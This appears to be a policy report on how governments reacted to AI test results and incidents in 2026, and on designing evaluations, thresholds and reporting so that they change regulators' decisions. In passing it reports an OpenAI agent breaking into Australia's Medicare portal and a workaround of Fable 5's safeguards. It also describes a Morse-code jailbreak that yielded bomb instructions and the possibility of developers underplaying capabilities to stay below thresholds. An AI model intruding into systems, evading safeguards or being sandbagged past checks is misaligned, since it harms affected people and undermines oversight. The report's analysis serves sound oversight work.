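In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government wasn't told until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, his government was planning tougher treatment of AI companies. A test score alone probably wouldn't have put this on the prime minister's agenda, since Astra's rating had recently been public without any comparable Australian reaction. The breach also gave OpenAI's critics a real victim to point to, which a test on a simulated network doesn't. However, the planned crackdown has not yet become a rule.

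The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI during the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. It didn't need an AI law because it relied on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. Its questions about incidents suggest that events such as the Hugging Face attack mattered, but it is unclear which incident, if any, set off the investigation.

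| Finding or incident | Public evidence | Known government response | Would it have differed otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Many tests, with independent confirmation | Voluntary review and better defences, after about two months | Very probably |
| Fable 5 workaround, June 2026 | One company's report | Ban on foreign users, a day after officials heard | The timing, probably |
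| DeepSeek, September 2025 | CAISI's published tests | Mostly bans that were already in place | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | The developer's tests, later AISI's | No public restriction | No sign of it |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | A real intrusion | Plans for a crackdown, within about two months of learning of it | Probably |
| Incidents at AI companies, 2026 | Real events, not all public | FTC demands for documents | Probably |

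### Scoring the five predictions

Six cases can't establish a general rule, and these six aren't independent. The Mythos results made officials more nervous about Fable 5, for example, and most of the decisions came from a single American administration with an unusual way of working. All six cases also became news. Journalists are unlikely to write about an official who reads an alarming report and does nothing, so we can't tell from these cases how often officials ignore results. A classified review could also have stopped a release without the public knowing. The scores below are therefore rough, and a few government records could change some of them.

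The cases support the first prediction, that the strength of a result would be a weak predictor of action. The most forceful American measure followed one company's report within a day. Repeated and independently confirmed results led to a voluntary order after two months, and the Critical rating led to no public restriction. Amazon's report may have been alarming only because earlier tests had shown what the underlying model could do, in which case officials were responding to strong evidence about the model's abilities as well as weak evidence about its safeguards. That could explain the response to Fable 5, but not why the government openly restricted Sol and not the more capable Astra.

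The prediction about existing powers was also fairly accurate. Export controls took a day, the order took about two months, and Congress has passed no law on the subject. A stronger version of the prediction was that officials would use the powers they had even where those powers fitted the hazard badly. An American criminal could have exploited the Fable 5 workaround as easily as a foreign one, yet the directive named only foreigners. However, officials had first told Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, so they may have chosen export controls as the quickest legal way to get it off the market. The restriction on Sol fits the prediction less well because the government only asked for it. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

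The prediction that governments would respond more to incidents than to scores was wrong, at least for the United States. The June order and the Fable 5 directive both followed tests and demonstrations. No serious attack by Mythos or Fable 5 had prompted either one, and both came before the Hugging Face attack. Responses to real incidents were slower and mostly milder. The FTC asked for documents, Australia made plans, and in October the White House told developers to report security incidents.

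The mistake may have been to treat all test results as abstract scores. The history of drug regulation suggested that lawmakers wait until people have been harmed, but an official who learns that a model found vulnerabilities in the government's own classified systems within hours can easily see the danger. A demonstration on a system the official is responsible for may work much like an incident. The Critical rating, a category on a company's own scale, drew less visible reaction. If this explanation is right, the prediction should have distinguished between vivid and abstract evidence, but the explanation came after the fact and needs to be tested on new cases.

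Political timing can't be scored fairly, because nobody listed the relevant windows beforehand. The four American actions in June (the order, a national security memorandum, the directive and the request to OpenAI) don't count as separate evidence of a window, because each made the next more likely. The directive also depended on what one executive happened to mention on a phone call. The midterm elections may have encouraged the order, as CSIS suggests, but they didn't prompt a public response to Astra in September, when they were much closer. The one clear effect of a date is that officials finished the order's framework by its 60-day deadline.

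The last prediction was that evaluators close to government would gain access but lose some independence and freedom to publish. This looks right in the United States. The NSA could try Mythos on classified networks, which no outsider could do, but the public learned of the result from a senator and an anonymous official. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public knows its verdict only through the company being tested. CAISI's detailed reports on Chinese models, which suited the administration, were published in full. Britain is the exception, where AISI also works inside government but published unflattering results about Astra while the model was on sale. Openness therefore seems to depend more on who controls publication than on whether the evaluator is inside government.

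## How to design AI evaluations that can change a decision

Evaluators can't make a government act, but they can choose which tests to run, when to finish them and who gets the results. They can compare these choices by estimating the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a test result than without it. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) describes this value as "decision-change, not truth", so even a perfectly accurate test has zero value if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever it found.

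### What a test is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and holding back any model, safe or dangerous, causes a loss of 15. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. That is less than 15, so the regulator allows the release.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It will flag 17% of all models, made up of 8% that are dangerous and 9% that are safe. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cost 47 on average, so the regulator should hold it. An unflagged model has only a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should release it. The expected cost is now

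0.17 × 15 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.55

where 0.02 is the chance that a model is dangerous and the test misses it. The test is worth 10 − 4.55 = 5.45.

| Situation | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| The regulator acts on every warning | 5.45 |
| The regulator can't hold a release | 0 |
| Holding a model costs 50 | 0 |
| The regulator acts on one warning in four | 1.36 |
| A perfect test, but the regulator acts on one warning in four | 2.13 |
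| The result arrives when half the harm is past preventing | 1.45 |
| A cruder test, in time for the release | 3.08 |

If holding a model costs 50, the test is worthless, because the expected harm from a flagged model is only 47 and the regulator would release it anyway. The test is also worthless if holding costs less than about 2.4, because the regulator would then hold every model. The cruder test in the last row, which catches 60% of dangerous models and flags 15% of safe ones, is still worth about twice as much as the better test that arrives late.

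If officials now act on a quarter of warnings, persuading them to act on 40% would help slightly more than making the test perfect. An evaluator might therefore do better to spend money on getting officials to act on warnings than on improving the test. Real regulators would know these numbers only roughly, but a rough estimate is often enough to identify a test that couldn't change a decision.

The figure of 5.45 is also an upper bound. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal would help someone who used it optimally, and notes that real people may misread the signal or give it the wrong weight.

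The test's value also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the developer would bear the full loss of 15 from a delay but only 20 of the 100 from a disaster. Its average loss from releasing a flagged model would then be 9.4, less than the 15 from delaying, so it would release the model anyway and the test would be worth nothing to it. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whose objectives a test represents and which harms it considers. In this example, officials would then know not to rely on the developer to act.

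### Choosing the decision before the test

Before testing, evaluators should find out which decision the result could change and who will make it. They can ask that person what they would do after a high score and after a low one. If the answers are the same, the evaluators need a different test or a different decision-maker.

The decision also affects what to measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a task in which a model gets flawed code and has to use the flaw to reach hidden information. This may test whether the model can exploit a flaw but not whether it can do new research to find one. A regulator deciding whether to warn software companies about a wave of newly discovered flaws would need a test of the second ability.

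Naming the decision and who will make it takes little effort, and the arithmetic above supports doing so. But the evidence that it works comes mostly from individual cases and interviews with officials, like those at the General Services Administration. Nobody seems to have compared evaluations that named a decision-maker with similar ones that didn't.

The evidence is better for attaching the result to an existing procedure. In the US city trials, the strongest predictor of adoption was whether the letter already existed, and DellaVigna and colleagues recommend considering barriers to adoption from the design stage. The finding is observational, though, and concerns letters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a case closer to AI, a firm's own evaluation programme. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed its live system only three times in five months. Limited capacity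 to make repairs may explain this, but so could a policy of bundling many changes into a few updates.

A suitable procedure for an AI regulator might be the review during the American 30-day access period or the report that developers send to the EU's AI Office. If none exists, evaluators could help officials write one before testing starts. The procedure needs to specify who receives the result, what they can order and how they will check that the developer complies.

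### Agreeing thresholds and responses

Officials who agree on a threshold in advance commit themselves before they know which company the result will upset. This should make an unwelcome score harder to explain away, but no experiment has tested this. OpenAI's response when Astra approached the company's "Critical" threshold is only weak evidence for agreeing on a response in advance, because the Hugging Face attack also influenced OpenAI.

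A useful rule also covers unclear results. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) describe one for toxic chemicals in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. The regulator sets a target level of risk and estimates a range for the true risk, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The regulator acts if the whole range is above the target, does nothing if the whole range is below it, and asks for more data if the range includes the target.

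Suppose a regulator adapts this rule to a hacking test and sets the target at a 10% success rate. With 29 runs and the usual exact confidence limits, seven or more break-ins would trigger a delay, one to six would require more runs, and zero would clear the model. Twenty runs would be too few to clear any model, because a model that failed all 20 could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%. The regulator should work out how many runs it needs before the test, to avoid discovering a shortfall during a dispute with the developer.

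#### Proposals for common thresholds

Most published thresholds are much vaguer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that they are still largely qualitative or based on capability alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but hadn't explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies often don't say whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker.

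*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for all developers. Under its cyber proposal, a developer would have to add safeguards if its model can complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier. Testers would use a budget of 100 million tokens and fixed tools, and would choose the number of runs in advance.

The rule applies when the lower confidence limit on the success rate is above zero. With the exact method the proposal uses, a single success always meets this condition, so the limit gives no extra protection against a fluke, although a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. The number of runs matters more. A model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all of ten runs, but only about a 4% chance of failing all of 30.

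Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of financial harm use values they chose themselves, and that they found too little evidence to set a similar minimum for biological weapons. An outside tester could check today whether a model had crossed their cyber threshold, but no public body could enforce that threshold. Anthropic never set a firm cyber threshold of its own, and it removed the category from its safety policy in February 2026.

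#### Ageing and gaming

The most obvious objection to fixed thresholds is that they become outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones before Anterola and colleagues published their proposal in July. By December, two models had beaten AISI's much harder range. A threshold that every leading model exceeds may still justify basic safeguards, but it can't help officials decide which new model needs more attention.

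Developers could also try to keep a score just below a threshold by putting less effort into drawing out what their model can do. In trials of how much a model helped people plan a biological attack, Anthropic measured improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2. Nothing suggests that Anthropic aimed for 1.97, but the trials were small and the scores came without confidence intervals, so the result provides little assurance that the true figure was below 2.

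The three-way rule for toxic chemicals reduces this problem, because a result just under the threshold leads to more testing. Outside testers could also use private tasks and set their own minimum level of effort. Ageing is harder to deal with, because officials could review thresholds every few months but might then raise them each time models improve. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a similar danger in comparing each model only with earlier AI systems, since a large increase in risk can seem normal if it happens in small steps. Comparing models with people who don't use AI would give officials a fixed reference point.

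### Delivering the result in time

Hagiwara and colleagues included delay in their calculations and found that timeliness greatly affected a test's value, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty less. Their two examples rest on simplified assumptions. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI from simulations in which late testing delays officials' discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. In a real case, the British institute lost early access in September 2026, and three models went on sale before it could test them. Results that arrive after a launch clearly can't affect it, but it is less clear how often earlier results would change the decision.

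An evaluator can save time by testing in stages. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with cheap question sets and keeping slow, expensive expert testing for models that score high. The score that triggers expert testing should be low, because the question sets will miss some dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators usually measure a substitute for the real danger, and that a model may cross a danger threshold between tests because they can't test constantly.

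### Presenting the result

Officials also need to know how far the result applies to real settings. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they meant to measure, record every human intervention, report costs and release the logs. This should make the result easier to interpret, but it may not make officials more likely to act. Spohn and colleagues surveyed local government staff and found that a successful replication made little difference unless it showed a larger effect than the original study. Respondents also thought that programmes with large effects were more likely to work elsewhere, even when the studies were otherwise identical. If officials treat AI results the same way, a high break-in rate will by itself make a test seem realistic, so evaluators should state the test's main limitation next to the headline number.

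Comparisons help officials judge the size of a result. This is the only step here that researchers have tested in randomised experiments with government staff. Toma and Bell found that side-by-side displays made officials more sensitive to impact, but those officials were valuing hypothetical spending programmes, which is quite different from responding to a hazard. For a hacking test, the natural comparisons are the previous model and a team of human professionals on the same network.

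Evaluators should also arrange to share results with a second audience in case the first does nothing or keeps them secret. This could be the developer's board, a security agency or the organisations that an attacker would target. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a second audience can bring about a decision, but not that the decision will be good. Publication alone seems less effective, since AISI's published results on Astra led to no known restriction.

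### A sample one-page result

The model, the people and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Heron 2: result of the network attack test | |
|---|---|
| Decision | The director of release review must decide by 12 May whether Heron 2 can go on general sale on 14 May. She can delay it by up to 30 days. |
| Rule agreed on 3 March | No break-ins in 29 runs: release. Seven or more: delay until the safeguards pass a further test. One to six: run more tests. |
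| Result | Heron 2 took over the test network in 11 of 29 runs, at about $300 a run. Heron 1 failed all 29 of its runs. Human professionals succeeded in 3 of 6 attempts, at about $40,000 each. |
| Main limitation | The network had automatic alarms but no security staff. Nobody tested cloud systems. |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate on this network is probably between 21% and 58%. A second team with different tools got 9 of 29. |
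| Safeguards | Testers got forbidden help from the public version in 6 of 200 attempts. The developer has since blocked four of the six methods. |
| What follows | Under the agreed rule, general release waits. The director could still allow a limited release to security companies. |
| Best argument against delay | Freely available models may reach this level within months, so a delay might achieve little. |
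| Track record | This test has led to five delays. Later evidence supported three of them. |
| Other recipients | The developer's board and the national cyber agency have this page. The testers will publish a summary on 14 June, whatever the director decides. |

The page gives counts because a percentage change can make a small effect sound impressive, as with the city letters. It also gives the best argument against the response the rule requires, so the director doesn't have to rely on the developer's lobbyists for it.

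Anyone who wanted to check the result would still need a full technical report. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for a longer assessment and a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life. Nobody has tested whether officials make better decisions with a page like this one.

### Who should do the testing

Several proposals would give more of the work to outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says these assessors can use different methods to check whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound, or add expertise that the developer lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends examining whole companies as well as individual models. It sets out several levels of assurance and considers alternatives to having a company pay its own auditor.

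The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess models under the June executive order. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres depend on government money, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the administration.

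Lawmakers have made similar proposals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would introduce independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought an earlier draft from two of the bill's sponsors, which would have overridden state laws for three years, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a proposal in Massachusetts would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, which could be too slow for a model released just after an assessment.

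California's SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state now needs more capacity to check what companies report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns of a more basic problem, which is that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. A law could therefore require companies to hire assessors before the assessors have good tests to run.

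Outside assessors also need access, which can reduce their independence. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, which should let the team find things that an outsider would miss. But people who work alongside a company's staff may become slower to criticise them, and the company could end the arrangement. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that losing official relationships with developers wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. An evaluator that relies on such access for most of its work is in a weaker position. A fixed-term contract, a right to publish and funding from another source would help it stay independent.

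### False alarms, secrecy and advocacy

In the worked example, 53% of warnings concern safe models. Acting on every warning is still worthwhile, but a regulator that delays nine safe models for every eight dangerous ones may soon lose public support. A stricter test that caught 70% of dangerous models and flagged only 3% of safe ones would be worth about the same (5.55), and 72% of its warnings would concern dangerous models. If officials start ignoring warnings after too many false alarms, the stricter test is clearly better.

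Capability tests are likely to produce false alarms because they measure only part of the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping a non-expert make a weapon. A model's failure on a test suggests it is safe in that respect only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. The risk of a false alarm is a good reason to confirm an alarming result with a more realistic test before restricting a model for long.

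Publishing a result can spread dangerous information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. It also describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release. An evaluator who finds such a trick can tell the developer privately and publish the failure rate once the developer has fixed the problem. Kapoor and colleagues similarly told Apple that their AI agent had got an app into the App Store four weeks before they told the public. The delay needs a fixed end date, or the developer can keep the result secret indefinitely.

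Evaluators who want their results to matter may also start choosing tests and wording to get a particular response. Some also have money at stake. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues present auditing protocols as one of the field's ten most important needs, and disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells auditing services and could profit from the recommendations. That financial interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the ranking drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. But it is a good reason to want support from people who don't sell auditing services.

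Evaluators can limit this by writing two versions of the summary page before the test, one for a high score and one for a low score, and showing both to someone who disagrees with them. They should also publish results that don't support any action. A result that correctly leads a regulator to leave a safe model alone is as useful to the public as a justified warning, though it will probably get less attention.

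### Measuring uptake

To find out whether any of this works, governments would need to record test results and the decisions made after them. Rao notes that researchers had not rigorously studied how policy evaluation results relate to key decisions such as spending. AI is new enough that officials could start keeping records before most of the decisions are made.

For each test, the register should record the planned decision, its owner and the agreed response before anyone knows the result. Officials would then add the result, the date it arrived, what they decided and why. If a regulator had planned to allow a release on 14 May and delayed it three days after a bad result, the result probably changed the decision. Without the earlier entry, officials could say they had always intended to wait. The register should include tests that changed no decision. Classified entries could go to an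 auditor or a legislative committee and become public later.

A register would need many entries to show whether officials act more often on strong results than on weak ones. If they acted on 60% of strong results and 20% of weak ones, the register would need about 46 results, split evenly between strong and weak, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Successive tests of the same company's models wouldn't be fully independent, so the number needed would be higher. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the results caused the action, because officials may already be more worried about the models that get high scores.

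Researchers could test how evaluation results affect officials' decisions by adapting Spohn and colleagues' survey to describe invented AI results instead of programmes. They could vary the break-in rate, the presence of a security team, the strength of the safeguards and whether the agency already had the power to act. Each official would choose whether to allow a release, delay it or ask for more tests. Few officials make such decisions, and response rates to surveys like this are low, so agencies would probably have to include the exercise in staff training.

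Researchers could also measure how much officials want a result, as in the lottery-ticket experiment with Brazilian officials that Columbia Business School summarises. But survey answers, and even bids, are only indirect evidence of what officials would do about a real model whose developer was angry. A better experiment would use real results and give every office the same warning, so that nobody missed important information. Researchers would randomly choose which offices also got the one-page version, then check in the register what each office did.
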